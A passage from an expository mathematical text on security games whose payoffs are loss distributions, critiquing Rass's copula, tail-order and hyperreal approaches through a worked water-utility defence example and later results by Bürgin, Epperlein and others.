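Independence fails if the attacker learns something about the day's draw, perhaps from an employee or by watching the team's van. The provider must then replace pᵢqⱼ with a joint probability π_ij, the chance that defence i and attack j occur together:

F(r) = Σᵢ Σⱼ π_ij F_ij(r).

Rass distinguishes this situation from a correlated equilibrium, in which both players act on related signals. Here he expects information to flow only one way, because an attacker will not warn the utility.

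Suppose each site still receives half the visits and half the attacks, and let t be the probability that both the team and the attacker go to the pumping station. The other joint probabilities follow from the totals: t for both going to the control centre, and 0.5 − t for each of the two mismatches. The chance of a 10-million repair is then

0.2t + 0.5(0.5 − t) = 0.25 − 0.3t.

If both sides choose by flipping independent coins, t is 0.25 and the chance is 17.5%. The chance rises to 25% (t = 0) if the attacker always strikes the site without the team, and falls to 10% (t = 0.5) if he always strikes the site with the team. The overall frequencies of visits and attacks are the same in all three cases, so records that count them separately would not reveal the leak.

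### Rass's use of copulas

Rass proposes to construct the joint probabilities with a copula, a function that joins separate distributions into a joint one. Let X be the number of the defence and Y the number of the attack, and let Pᵢ = p₁ + … + pᵢ and Qⱼ = q₁ + … + qⱼ be the cumulative probabilities. A result called Sklar's theorem guarantees that there is a copula C with

Pr(X ≤ i, Y ≤ j) = C(Pᵢ, Qⱼ).

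The probability of a single cell is then

π_ij = C(Pᵢ, Qⱼ) − C(Pᵢ₋₁, Qⱼ) − C(Pᵢ, Qⱼ₋₁) + C(Pᵢ₋₁, Qⱼ₋₁),

with P₀ = Q₀ = 0.

Rass derives this formula correctly, but in the last line of the derivation he replaces the cumulative probabilities with the individual ones, pᵢ and qⱼ. The result is wrong even for independent choices, where C(x, y) = xy. For two fair coins, the altered formula gives the first cell a probability of 0.25 and the other three a probability of 0, so the total is 0.25 instead of 1. If the utility visits the station on 80% of days, one cell gets a probability of −0.3. Keeping the cumulative probabilities corrects the error.

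His advice on choosing a copula is a more serious problem. For a "complete lack of knowledge" about how the choices interact, he recommends C(x, y) = min{x, y}, noting that no copula exceeds it and comparing it to the rule that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. But a high joint cumulative probability does not mean a high loss. According to *On Minimal Copulas under the Concordance Order* (2018), the minimum copula represents the strongest positive dependence, in which two variables rise and fall together. That can be a cautious assumption for an insurer, because large losses on two policies then arrive together, but in the game X and Y are labels for actions, not losses.

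With two coins, the minimum copula assigns probability 0.5 to each cell where the team and the attacker are at the same site. The attacker therefore runs into the team every day, and the chance of a 10-million repair is 10%, the lowest possible. A utility that followed Rass's advice because it knew nothing would be making the most optimistic assumption.

The result also depends on how the modeller numbers the actions. If the control centre becomes attack 1 and the pumping station attack 2, the same copula sends the attacker to the unguarded site every day, and the chance rises to 25% even though the sites and players are unchanged. The opposite extreme, C(x, y) = max{x + y − 1, 0}, has the same defect. *Extremal Dependence Concepts* (2015) describes it as pairing high values of one variable with low values of the other, but the sites have no order. *Identifying treatment effects on categorical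 outcomes in IV models* (2025) likewise finds the usual copula construction less natural for unordered categories.

Geenens (2019), in *An essay on copula modelling for discrete random vectors*, raises a more general objection to copulas for variables with separate values. Infinitely many copulas can produce the same joint table, and some of them would normally represent dependence even when the choices in the table are independent. In a two-by-two table with fixed totals, only one number remains to choose anyway. Geenens favours the odds ratio,

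ω = (π₁₁ π₂₂)/(π₁₂ π₂₁),

which equals 1 when the choices are independent. Exchanging the two attacks turns ω into 1/ω, so a modeller can allow for the numbering. In the utility, an odds ratio of 1/9 gives t = 0.125: the attacker finds the unguarded site three times in four, and the chance of a 10-million repair is about 21%. Larger tables need more odds ratios, 81 of them for ten defences and ten attacks.

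A utility that knows only the totals can report the whole range, here 10% to 25%, and plan for the upper end, rather than choose one of these numbers.

### Letting the attacker respond

Fixing the totals has another drawback. An attacker who sees where the team is will change his targets when the utility changes its schedule, so his overall attack frequencies are not fixed in advance. It is more natural to model his response directly:

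π_ij = pᵢ s(j | i),

where s(j | i) is the probability that he chooses attack j after observing defence i. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Information-Flow Control via Protocol Composition* (2018) uses this idea for games in which the defender moves first. If the attacker can observe the defender's action, each of his pure strategies is a rule that assigns an attack to every defence. The utility's opponent has four such rules, which produce the following distributions when the team tosses its coin:

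| Attacker's rule | 1 million | 3 million | 10 million | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always strike the pumping station | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 3.85 |
| Always strike the control centre | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 3.00 |
| Strike where the team is | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 2.80 |
| Strike where the team is not | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 4.05 |

The last rule does the most damage, both on average and in the chance of a 10-million repair.

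Now suppose the utility sends the team to the pumping station on 80% of days. An attacker who follows the last rule strikes the control centre on those days and the station on the others, so the chance of a 10-million repair becomes 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 28%. A model that kept his attacks evenly divided between the sites could not give a figure above 22%, whatever copula it used. Models that fix how often each site is attacked can therefore understate the losses from a leak.

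If the team's location leaks to the attacker on one day in five and he tosses his coin on the other days, the utility can mix the two outcome distributions. The chance of a 10-million repair is then 0.8 × 0.175 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 19%.

The attacker may also learn whether some targets are protected without learning about the rest. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2015), in *Security Games with Information Leakage*, consider four targets and a defender who can protect two at a time. If the attacker strikes target 1 or 2, the defender gains 1 point if that target is protected and loses 2 if it is not. For targets 3 and 4, the gain is 2 and the loss is 1. Without a leak, the defender does best by protecting targets 1 and 2 with probability 2/3 each and targets 3 and 4 with probability 1/3 each, for an expected loss of 0.

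Suppose the attacker can see whether target 1 is protected. If the defender always protects either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4, the attacker can then work out which other targets are protected, and the expected loss rises to 4/3. If the defender instead spreads the probability over all six pairs, protecting each target just as often, the expected loss falls to 8/9. The best defence always protects target 1 and randomises only over its partner, so the attacker learns nothing new from the observation and the expected loss is 1/3. To predict the losses from a leak, the utility therefore needs to know which sites are protected at the same time, as well as how often each is protected.

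In all these calculations, the leak changes which cell occurs, but it might also change the loss in that cell. *Leakage and Protocol Composition in a Game-Theoretic Perspective* (2018) analyses attacks on secret information whose success depends on whether the attacker knows the defender's action. A physical attack can work the same way. An intruder who knows the inspectors are across town can take his time at the pumps, and may do more damage than one who expects them at any moment. The utility would then need separate loss distributions for informed and uninformed attackers.

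### More than one attack

The outcome distribution describes a single attack. Game theory often justifies mixed strategies by the average result over many rounds, but Rass explicitly considers the outcome of one. A provider also has to survive the rounds in between. If n attacks are independent and both players keep the same mixed strategies, the largest loss is at most r only if every loss is, so

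Pr(largest loss ≤ r) = F(r)ⁿ.

Suppose the water utility faces one attack a month. The chance that no repair in a year costs more than 3 million is 0.825¹² ≈ 0.10, so the chance of at least one 10-million repair is about 90%. After only four attacks, a 10-million repair is more likely than not. Even if the team were at the right site every time, the chance over twelve attacks would be 1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72%. To reduce it to 10%, the chance per attack would have to be below 0.9%, far lower than in any cell of the table.

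The average loss per attack becomes more predictable over the same year, because its variance falls from 9.99 to 9.99/12 ≈ 0.83 while its mean stays at 3.425 million. A utility that can borrow in bad months may care mainly about this average, or about the yearly total, which has a mean of 41.1 million. A utility that would go bankrupt after a single 10-million repair should look at the largest loss.

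If the strategies or the losses change from one attack to the next, the provider can multiply the different values of F(r) together instead of raising one to a power. The assumption that attacks are independent is harder to drop, and it is especially doubtful when the probabilities come from a survey of experts. Suppose half the experts put the chance of a 10-million repair at 5% per attack and the other half at 30%. The average is 17.5%, as before, but whichever group is right will be right all year. The chance of at least one such repair in twelve attacks is then about 72% instead of 90%, while the chance of five or more rises from about 4% to 14%. To tell these situations apart, the provider has to calculate the year's risk separately for each group's estimate before combining the results.

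## Reducing each loss distribution to one number

The simplest way to compare loss distributions is to replace each one with a single number. If the water utility does this in every cell of its table, it has an ordinary zero-sum game and can solve it as before. The hard part is choosing the number. If the utility uses the average repair cost, it should send its team to the pumping station on 84% of days. If it uses the chance of a 10-million repair, it should send the team there on only 33% of days.

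### Minimising the expected loss

The most common choice is the expected loss. In millions of euros, the cell means calculated earlier form this table:

| | A1: attack the pumping station | A2: attack the control centre |
|---|---|---|
| D1: inspect the pumping station | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| D2: inspect the control centre | 4.2 | 2.1 |

If the team goes to the station with probability p₁, the expected loss is 4.2 − 0.7p₁ against A1 and 2.1 + 1.8p₁ against A2. These are equal at p₁ = 0.84. The defender therefore plays (0.84, 0.16), the attacker plays (0.72, 0.28), and the value of the game is 3.612 million. Under the best fixed defence, always inspecting the station, the expected loss can reach 3.9 million.

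This works because the expected loss is linear in each player's probabilities, so von Neumann's theorem guarantees an equilibrium. For larger tables, the defender can find p by linear programming, a standard method for optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints:

minimise v, subject to Σᵢ pᵢ a_ij ≤ v for every attack j, Σᵢ pᵢ = 1 and pᵢ ≥ 0.

Here a_ij is the mean loss in cell (i, j), and v is the guarantee. Each attack adds one constraint, and ordinary software can handle thousands of them.

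Infrastructure models often reduce each loss distribution to an expected value. *Game Theory for Secure Critical Interdependent Gas-Power-Water Infrastructure* (Ferdowsi, Sanjab and colleagues, 2017) considers an attacker who disturbs linked gas, power and water systems to raise the cost of generating electricity. The defender divides limited communication capacity among the filters that detect such attacks. At the mixed equilibrium, the expected rise in cost is 35% lower than when every filter gets an equal share. Lin and colleagues also score their sensor game by expected utility. In *Geopolitical Risk, Firm Resilience, and Regulation* (Auray and Loss, 2026), an attacker decides whether to strike firms based on expected damage.

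The expected-loss solution, however, leaves the water utility with a large risk. An attack on the control centre leads to a 10-million repair with probability 0.84 × 0.3 + 0.16 × 0.1 = 26.8%, compared with 11.6% for an attack on the station. Both attacks cost 3.612 million on average, so they count as equally bad in the calculation.

### The case against averages

Rass objects to averages mainly because they discard information, which is already scarce in security. *Games over Probability Distributions Revisited* adds that a precise-looking average may rest on rough estimates, and that the actual loss can exceed the average. The disappointment rate measures this last risk.

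The paper illustrates false precision with a lightning protection example from a 2012 conference paper by Münch. It puts the likelihood of a strike around Munich at about 1.24 × 10⁻⁶ and the cost of a repair at $10,000. It gives the expected loss as $0.124, but the product is $0.0124. The paper describes going without protection because of such a figure as clearly implausible.

Correcting the arithmetic makes the figure look even more absurd, but the inputs may be at fault. If the chance of a strike really were about one in 800,000 and the loss never exceeded $10,000, spending almost nothing on protection would be reasonable. The paper does not state what area or period the likelihood covers. It may come from a rate of 1.24 strikes per square kilometre per year, which is 1.24 × 10⁻⁶ per square metre. A plant covering 1,000 square metres would then face a chance of about one in 800 each year,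 and an expected annual repair cost of $12.40. A strike can also start a fire or kill someone, and the $10,000 excludes those losses. A more complete estimate might therefore justify protection without any change to the decision rule.

Using whole distributions also does not remove the need for precise estimates. The water utility needs four numbers for its table of means and eight for its table of distributions (two free probabilities per cell). If it does not trust its experts to estimate a mean, it has little reason to trust them to estimate the probability of a 10-million repair. The objection about losses above the mean is stronger, as the earlier example of a network intrusion that sometimes spreads showed.

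### Giving large losses more weight

Economists usually answer this last objection by having the provider assign each loss L a number u(L) for how bad it is, with u rising faster than L. A 10-million repair then counts for more than ten 1-million repairs. The expected value of u is still linear in the players' probabilities, so an equilibrium exists and linear programming finds it.

For the water utility, let u(1) = 1 and u(3) = 3, and let c be the weight of a 10-million repair. The best defence inspects the station with probability

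p₁ = (1.1 + 0.1c)/(0.3c − 0.5),

for any c of at least 8. A weight of c = 10 reproduces the expected-loss game. Larger weights move the team towards the control centre:

| Weight of a 10-million repair | Inspect the station | Greatest expected loss | Greatest chance of a 10-million repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.0% | 3.61 million | 26.8% |
| 20 | 56.4% | 3.81 million | 21.3% |
| 100 | 37.6% | 3.94 million | 17.5% |
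| Only 10-million repairs count | 33.3% | 3.97 million | 16.7% |

A curved utility function can therefore express a strong aversion to large losses within ordinary game theory. Players can also convert the result back into money by rating a random cost at u⁻¹(E(u(cost))), the certain cost that would be equally bad. Mavronicolas and Monien (2015) show in *The Complexity of Equilibria for Risk-Modeling Valuations* that every finite game still has an equilibrium under this rating if u is increasing and strictly convex.

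The weight c is hard to choose. Doubling it from 10 to 20 changes where the team goes on more than a quarter of all days, and few managers could say whether a 10-million repair is twice or ten times as bad as its price suggests. The provider has to state its preferences with the kind of precision Rass wanted to avoid. It can at least solve the game for several values of c and compare the results, as in the table.

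Some preferences do not fit any utility function. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes that a decision-maker can rank any two options consistently, and that mixing both with the same third option does not reverse their ranking. It also assumes that if one option lies between a better and a worse one, some lottery between those two is exactly as good as the middle option. The tail order describes a provider who violates this last condition by refusing even the slightest increase in the chance of the worst loss, however much that would reduce other losses.

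### Limiting the chance of a large loss

The last row of the table comes from a threshold game, in which the utility minimizes only the chance that a repair costs more than 3 million. Each cell is then the probability of a 10-million repair: 0.1 and 0.3 in the first row, 0.2 and 0.1 in the second. The chance is 0.2 − 0.1p₁ against A1 and 0.1 + 0.2p₁ against A2, so the best p₁ is 1/3. The defender plays (1/3, 2/3), the attacker plays (2/3, 1/3), and the chance is 1/6 under either attack.

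The two defences compare as follows:

| Defence | Expected loss, A1 | Expected loss, A2 | Chance of 10 million, A1 | Chance of 10 million, A2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.84, 0.16) | 3.612 | 3.612 | 11.6% | 26.8% |
| (1/3, 2/3) | 3.967 | 2.700 | 16.7% | 16.7% |

The threshold defence raises the greatest expected loss by about 10%. It improves the guarantee only because it reduces the larger risk at the control centre, and it makes a 10-million repair more likely if the attacker strikes the station. A utility with good reason to expect attacks on the station would increase both its expected loss and its chance of a 10-million repair by switching.

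Threshold games need no monetary values. A provider that has only ordered loss classes, such as "medium" and "high", cannot meaningfully average the class numbers, but it can minimise the chance of a loss above "medium". However, every loss above the threshold counts the same, so the defence would not change if the worst repair cost 100 million instead of 10 million. The choice of threshold also matters. With a threshold of 1 million, an attack on the station causes a loss above the threshold with probability 90% wherever the team is, so every defence has the same guarantee.

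A provider can also fix the probability and minimise the amount. The 80% quantile of a loss is the smallest amount that the loss has at least an 80% chance of not exceeding. Regulators use limits of this kind, such as the rules mentioned in *Risk, Security and Robust Solutions* (Ermoliev and von Winterfeldt, 2010) under which an insurer's reserves may fall short only about once in 800 years.

Quantiles are not linear in the players' probabilities. Against an attack on the control centre, the 80% quantile is 10 million if the team is always at the station and 1 million if it is always at the centre. If the team tosses a coin, the quantile is 3 million, not the average of 5.5 million. A small change in the probabilities can also make the quantile jump. With the coin toss, the chance of a 10-million repair is exactly 20%, so visiting the station even slightly more often raises the quantile from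 3 to 10 million. Ermoliev and von Winterfeldt warn that using quantiles directly destroys continuity even in otherwise linear problems.

*Solution of a Satisficing Model for Random Payoff Games* (Cassidy, Field and Kirby, 1972) solves such problems in two steps. The first fixes an amount and finds the greatest confidence of achieving it, which is a linear problem. The second searches for the amount at which this confidence reaches the required level. For the water utility, the greatest confidence of staying within 1 million is 10%, within 3 million 83.3%, and within 10 million 100%. A required confidence of 80% gives a limit of 3 million. At 90% the limit is 10 million, the most a repair can cost, so every defence satisfies it.

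This work grew out of chance-constrained programming, a branch of optimisation in which a condition has to hold only with a stated probability. In *Chance-Constrained Games with Partially Controllable Strategies* (1968), Charnes, Kirby and Raike studied players whose strategies change at random before they can carry them out, as when a patrol does not reach its assigned site. In *Random-Payoff Two-Person Zero-Sum Games* (1974), Blau treated the entries of the payoff table as random instead. He formulated two related chance-constrained models and, under certain assumptions, converted both into problems without random quantities.

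### The average of the worst cases

A quantile does not depend on how bad the losses beyond it are. The tail average, also called conditional value at risk, corrects this by taking the mean loss in a stated worst share of cases. For the worst 20%, a distribution with a 1/6 chance of 10 million and a large chance of 3 million has a tail average of

(10 × 1/6 + 3 × 1/30)/0.2 = 8.83 million.

The 10-million repairs fill 1/6 of the probability, and the 3-million repairs fill the remaining 1/30 of the worst fifth.

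The tail average is not linear in the probabilities either, but a formula makes it manageable. Gangwani and Sinha (2026), in *Data-Driven Games with Coherent Risk Measures*, give it for rewards. For a loss L and a worst share α, it becomes

T(L) = min over z of { z + (1/α) E[max(0, L − z)] }.

The number z is a cut-off, and the expectation is the average excess of the loss over z, where the excess is zero for losses below z. The z that minimizes the formula is a quantile of the loss, and the minimum is the tail average.

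The defender's problem is then to choose p and z so as to minimise the largest value, over all attacks j, of

z + (1/α) Σᵢ pᵢ E[max(0, L_ij − z)].

The same z applies to all attacks because the attacker may randomise between them. For a given p, the expression is linear in the attacker's probabilities and convex in z, so the defender can choose z before knowing those probabilities without weakening the guarantee.

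Once z is fixed, the average excesses are ordinary numbers. The defender can put them in a table and solve a linear program, repeat this for each candidate cut-off, and keep the lowest result. For the worst 20% of cases, the water utility gets:

| Cut-off | Best defence for that cut-off | Upper bound on the tail average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | (0.84, 0.16) | 14.06 million |
| 3 million | (1/3, 2/3) | 8.83 million |
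| 10 million | any | 10 million |

The best cut-off is 3 million. The first row reproduces the expected-loss game because every repair costs at least 1 million, but its bound of 14 million is useless because no repair costs that much. The true greatest tail average of (0.84, 0.16) is 10 million, since more than 20% of attacks on the control centre then lead to a 10-million repair.

The tail average leads to the same defence as the threshold game here because only one possible loss exceeds 3 million. With several such losses, the two methods could lead to different defences. The tail average is also uninformative if it covers too small a share of outcomes. For the worst 10%, it is 10 million whatever the utility does, because no defence can guarantee that the chance of a 10 million repair is below 1/6.

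### Why an equilibrium may not exist

The utility's game still has an equilibrium, formed by the two threshold strategies, when the measure covers the worst 20% of losses, but it has none when the measure covers the worst 70%. A 70% share is much larger than a risk manager would normally choose, but the example shows how an equilibrium can fail to exist.

If the attacker strikes the station with probability 24/35 (about 68.6%), the tail average is 4.629 million whether the team is always at the station or always at the control centre. Choosing between the two by coin toss raises the tail average to 4.657 million. With expected losses, any mixture of two equally good defences would be just as good as either one.

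The reason is that the worst cases change when the two distributions are mixed. Always inspecting the station gives fewer 10-million repairs, while always inspecting the centre gives more 1-million repairs. The worst 70% of cases in the mixture can come unequally from the two defences, and their average is higher than if they were made up of the worst 70% from each. The tail average is therefore concave in the probabilities, so randomising never lowers it for a defender who already knows the attacker's probabilities, and may raise it.

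The defender would rather choose one site than randomise against this attacker. If the attacker strikes the station more often, the team should always be there, and if less often, it should always be at the centre. But if the team stays at either site, the attacker will strike the other, and then the team should move, so no pair of strategies is stable. In this table, this happens for every worst share between two thirds and 76%.

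The utility's best guarantee is still to inspect the station on about 42% of days, which keeps the tail average for the worst 70% to at most 4.664 million against every mixed attack. The attacker can force it up only to 4.629 million. The two figures would be equal if the game had an equilibrium. The best cut-off is about 2.7 million, which is not one of the possible repair costs, so a provider using the linear programs should also try cut-offs between the loss levels.

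In other games, an equilibrium may not exist even for smaller shares. Mavronicolas and Monien (2017), in *Conditional Value-at-Risk*, prove that for every share strictly between 0 and 1, some two-player game has no equilibrium when both players minimise the tail average of their costs. They also prove that deciding whether a two-player game has an equilibrium of this kind is NP-hard, so no efficient method for all such games is known. In these games, each player has its own costs, so the results do not show that the problem is equally hard in zero-sum games.

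Another common way to express caution is to add a variance penalty to the expected loss, but this can also destroy equilibria. Georgiou, Mavronicolas and Monien (2020), in *(In)Existence of Equilibria for 2-Players, 2-Values Games with Concave Valuations*, study games in which each player's loss is either low or high. One of their games, with three actions per player, has no equilibrium exactly when the players consider an even chance of either loss worse than the high loss for certain. If the losses are 0 and 1 and the players add γ times the variance to the mean, they rate the even chance at 0.5 + γ/4, which exceeds 1 when γ is greater than 2. A manager with such a penalty would choose the high loss for certain over an even chance of the low one, which is a good reason not to use a large variance penalty.

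### Averaging before measuring risk

Some recent papers prove that equilibria exist for risk-averse players, including players who use the tail average, but they apply the risk measure at a different stage from the calculations above. Gangwani and Sinha start with a set of scenarios, such as different states of the environment, each with its own table of payoffs. They first average over the players' random choices within each scenario, then measure the risk that remains between scenarios.

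In one of their examples, two players each have two actions. In the first scenario, they receive 1 if their actions match and 0 if they do not. In the second, the payoffs are reversed. The probability of the first scenario is known only to lie between 0.3 and 0.7, so every fixed pair of actions has a worst-case expected payoff of 0.3. If one player chooses by tossing a coin, the expected payoff is 0.5 in both scenarios, and the uncertainty no longer matters. Randomising therefore reduces risk in this model, which is why equilibria exist. It has the opposite effect on the tail average of a single outcome.

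Whether a provider can use the result depends on how often attacks occur. If a utility faces hundreds of small thefts during one dry summer, its daily choices average out within that scenario, so randomizing them does reduce its risk. In a single serious attack, the loss comes from one cell of the payoff matrix, and averaging over the random choices before applying the risk measure would hide part of the risk. The risk measure should then be applied to the mixture of loss distributions, although an equilibrium may not exist in that case.

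Modern chance-constrained games also average over the players' choices first. If the entries of the loss table are jointly normal, a weighted average of them is normal too, and its quantile is its mean plus a multiple of its standard deviation. For confidence levels above 50%, this quantile is a convex function of the defender's probabilities, so randomising can reduce it. Singh, Jouini and Lisser used this structure in 2016 to prove that equilibria exist when payoffs follow elliptical distributions, a family that includes the normal. In *Second-order cone programming formulation for two player zero-sum game with chance constraints* (2016), Singh and Lisser instead placed the uncertainty in the limits on the strategies. For example, a patrol schedule might have to stay within budget with 95% probability when the cost of each patrol is uncertain. They showed that an equilibrium can be computed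 with second-order cone programs, a class of convex problems that standard software solves efficiently. In *Robust Chance-Constrained Complex Zero-Sum Games* (2026), Madani, Lisser and Toffano extended these results to cases where the distribution is only partly known, and tested them on a contest between a radio transmitter and a jammer.

The attacker may be risk-averse as well. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (Sinha, 2026) studies a defender who commits to a mixed strategy and an attacker who observes it before choosing, each with their own attitude to risk. In the standard version of this game, the attacker always has a best reply that uses a single action. A risk-averse attacker may strictly prefer to spread his attacks, because this protects him against bad luck at any one target. Finding even an approximate solution is NP-hard.

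Sinha also tested the model on data from Lobéké National Park, where rangers patrol against poachers. More risk-averse attackers spread their attacks over more targets, which changed the best patrols. A defender who accounted for the players' attitudes to risk could do better than one who ignored them. But a provider using this model has to know what the attacker wants and how much risk he will accept, which the zero-sum game was meant to make unnecessary.

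## Ranking whole distributions by their worst outcomes

To summarise a loss distribution as a single number, the water utility must first decide how much weight to give a 10-million repair, what threshold to use, or what share of cases to average. Rass wanted to avoid such choices by ranking the distributions themselves. He needed a stochastic order, a rule for deciding which of two distributions is preferable, that worked for any two distributions that could come up in the game.

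### The usual stochastic order

The least controversial rule is the usual stochastic order. A loss X is at least as good as a loss Y if it has no greater chance of exceeding any level:

Pr(X > r) ≤ Pr(Y > r) for every r.

This is equivalent to E(u(X)) ≤ E(u(Y)) for every increasing function u, so all providers who consider larger losses worse agree on such a comparison, however much weight they give to a 10-million repair.

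For the water utility, only two levels matter:

| Cell | Chance of more than 1 million | Chance of more than 3 million |
|---|---|---|
| D1/A1: team at station, attack on station | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| D1/A2: team at station, attack on control centre | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| D2/A1: team at control centre, attack on station | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| D2/A2: team at control centre, attack on control centre | 0.2 | 0.1 |

D2/A2 is the best cell, because no other has a lower figure in either column. D1/A1 is better than D2/A1. The order does not rank D1/A2 against either of these. D1/A2 is less likely than D1/A1 to cost more than 1 million but more likely to cost more than 3 million. The utility therefore cannot tell which attack is worse when its team is at the pumping station, and it needs to know that to plan for the worst case.

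Some other orders have no such gaps. Bürgin, Epperlein and Wirth mention one, the germ order, in *Remarks on the tail order on moment sequences*. It ranks any two bounded losses. However, it compares the means first, and if they are equal, a defender who follows it chooses the loss with the larger variance, which a cautious provider is unlikely to want.

### Comparing high moments

Rass compares the moments of the two losses instead. He gave his order no name, and Bürgin later called it the tail order. A loss X₁ is at least as good as a loss X₂ if there is some number K such that

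E(X₁ᵏ) ≤ E(X₂ᵏ) for every k ≥ K.

Moments below K can point the other way. D1/A2 and D2/A1, which the usual stochastic order leaves unranked, need this allowance:

| k | k-th moment of D1/A2 | k-th moment of D2/A1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 31.5 | 26.4 |
| 3 | 303.3 | 219.0 |
| 4 | 3,008.7 | 2,056.8 |

D1/A2 is the worse cell despite its smaller mean, because all its higher moments are larger. Its k-th moment minus the other cell's is 0.1 × 10ᵏ − 0.6 × 3ᵏ + 0.5, which is −0.3 for k = 1 and positive for every larger k.

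This comparison refutes a remark in Rass's 2015 report that a defender prefers the distribution with the smaller mean, looks at the variance only if the means are equal, and looks at the skewness only if the variances are equal too. The high-order moments actually decide the ranking. The mistake doesn't affect his first example, which compares distributions with means of 30 and 31. The second is the first shifted up by 1, so all its moments are larger.

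In another of his examples, a gamma and a Weibull distribution have the same mean, about 9.7, and the same variance. The gamma distribution ranks as worse because it gives more probability to very large losses, even though it seems to lean towards smaller ones on a graph.

### Why the worst class decides

The k-th moment of D1/A2 is 0.6 + 0.1 × 3ᵏ + 0.3 × 10ᵏ. Dividing it by 10ᵏ gives

0.3 + 0.1 × 0.3ᵏ + 0.6 × 0.1ᵏ.

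For k = 10 this is 0.3000006, and as k grows it approaches 0.3, the chance of a 10-million repair. Comparing distributions by their high moments is therefore almost the same as comparing their chances of the worst loss.

The same argument works for any finite number of loss classes. Let the possible losses be v₁ < … < vₘ, with probabilities fᵢ under one distribution and gᵢ under the other, and let n be the highest class in which the two probabilities differ. Dividing the difference between the k-th moments by vₙᵏ gives

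(fₙ − gₙ) + Σᵢ₍ᵢ<ₙ₎ (fᵢ − gᵢ)(vᵢ/vₙ)ᵏ.

Each ratio vᵢ/vₙ is less than 1, so the sum shrinks to zero and the sign of fₙ − gₙ determines the ranking. The tail order is then a lexicographic comparison. The provider compares the chances of the worst class first, moves to the next worst only if they tie, and so on down the scale.

In the water utility's table, D1/A1 and D2/A2 tie at a 10% chance of a 10-million repair. D2/A2 is better because its chance of a 3-million repair is 10%, compared with 80% for D1/A1. From best to worst, the ranking is D2/A2, D1/A1, D2/A1, D1/A2. Ranking by expected loss would swap the last two.

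Like a threshold game, the tail order does not use the amounts of money, so a provider can use it with loss classes that have no monetary value. But changing the boundaries between classes can reverse the ranking. Suppose one defence leaves a 1% chance of a 10-million loss and a 30% chance of a 9-million loss, while another leaves a 2% chance of a 10-million loss and no chance of a 9-million one. The first defence is better if 9 and 10 million are separate classes, but worse if they share a class, because its chance of a loss in the worst class is then 31%, compared with 2% for the second.

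Rass's requirement that losses be at least 1 also excludes negative losses, which the tail order may be unable to rank. In Bürgin's example, a guaranteed loss of −1 has moments that alternate between −1 and 1, while the moments of a guaranteed loss of 0 are all 0.

For non-negative losses, the tail order never contradicts the usual stochastic order, because Lᵏ increases with L. It also ranks many more pairs. X₁ is better than X₂ if, from some level upwards, X₁ is no more likely than X₂ to exceed any level and is strictly less likely to exceed the starting level. Bürgin left this as an open question in his thesis, and he, Epperlein and Wirth later proved it for bounded losses.

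### The gap in Rass's proof

Two different distributions over finitely many classes always have a highest class in which they differ, but continuous losses have no such class. Rass therefore needed another argument to show that his order ranks every pair. He assumed that one density lies above the other on some stretch ending at the top of the range. High moments then depend on that stretch, and the loss with the higher density there is worse.

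Bürgin found the gap in this proof. Two continuous densities can cross infinitely often as they approach the upper end, so there may be no final interval on which one stays above the other. He notes that Rass has since revised the report to correct the error.

In one of Bürgin's examples, loss A is 2 − 1/2 with probability 1/2, 2 − 1/4 with probability 1/4, 2 − 1/8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Loss B is 2 − 1/3 with probability 2/3, 2 − 1/9 with probability 2/9, 2 − 1/27 with probability 2/27, and so on. As a threshold rises toward 2, the loss more likely to exceed it keeps switching between A and B.

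| Level | Chance that A exceeds it | Chance that B exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 50% | 33% |
| 1.8 | 25% | 33% |
| 1.9 | 12.5% | 11% |
| 1.95 | 6.25% | 11% |

The lead changes infinitely often before the level reaches 2. Bürgin's computer calculations suggest that B still has the larger moments, which would make it the worse loss. He did not prove this for A and B, but he proved that a more artificial pair behaves this way.

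Such pairs contradict another result in Rass's report, that losses above some threshold are always less likely under the better distribution. The result holds when there are finitely many classes. In general, though, a loss can rank as better than another even if it is more likely to exceed some levels arbitrarily close to the maximum.

### Moments that alternate

These examples did not settle whether two losses could keep alternating in which has the larger moment as the order of the moments increases. For most of his thesis work, Bürgin expected to prove that this was impossible. Then the mathematician Jeremias Epperlein constructed two bounded losses whose moments alternate in this way.

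The idea is to let the two losses take turns moving closer to a common maximum. Suppose the maximum is 2. The construction can start like this:

- Loss X is 1 with probability 1/2 and at least 1.9 otherwise. Loss Y is 1 with probability 3/4 and at most 2 otherwise. The second moment of X is then at least 2.305, while that of Y is at most 1.75.
- Now let Y be at least 1.99 whenever it is not 1. Let X be exactly 1.9 with probability 3/8, which leaves a probability of 1/8 for values between 1.9 and 2. Divided by 2³⁰, the 30th moment of Y is at least 0.215 and that of X is at most 0.206.
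- Move the remaining values of X so close to 2 that X has the larger moment again for some k above 30.

Repeating these steps forever gives two losses, X and Y, for which no K exists. Infinitely many of X's moments are larger than the corresponding moments of Y, and infinitely many are smaller, so the tail order cannot rank them.

The same problem arises with smooth, single-peaked densities, which may seem less artificial than Epperlein's losses with their infinitely many separate values. Bürgin, Epperlein and Wirth construct such a pair by taking one single-peaked density and adding slightly different ripples to its falling side. The ripples are too gentle to turn the fall into a rise, so neither density oscillates, but the difference between them does, and this makes the moments alternate.

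### Hyperreal numbers

Rass hoped to compare the moments using hyperreal numbers, an extension of the real numbers built from infinite sequences. He represented each loss by its sequence of moments, so a guaranteed loss of 3 million becomes 3, 9, 27 and so on. One sequence may be smaller than another in some positions and larger in others, so comparing them requires a rule for which positions count.

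A free ultrafilter provides such a rule by classifying every set of positions as large or small. Every finite set is small, and for any set, exactly one of the set and its complement is large. The intersection of two large sets is large, and so is any set that contains a large set. One hyperreal number is less than or equal to another if the inequality holds on a large set of positions, so any two hyperreal numbers are comparable.

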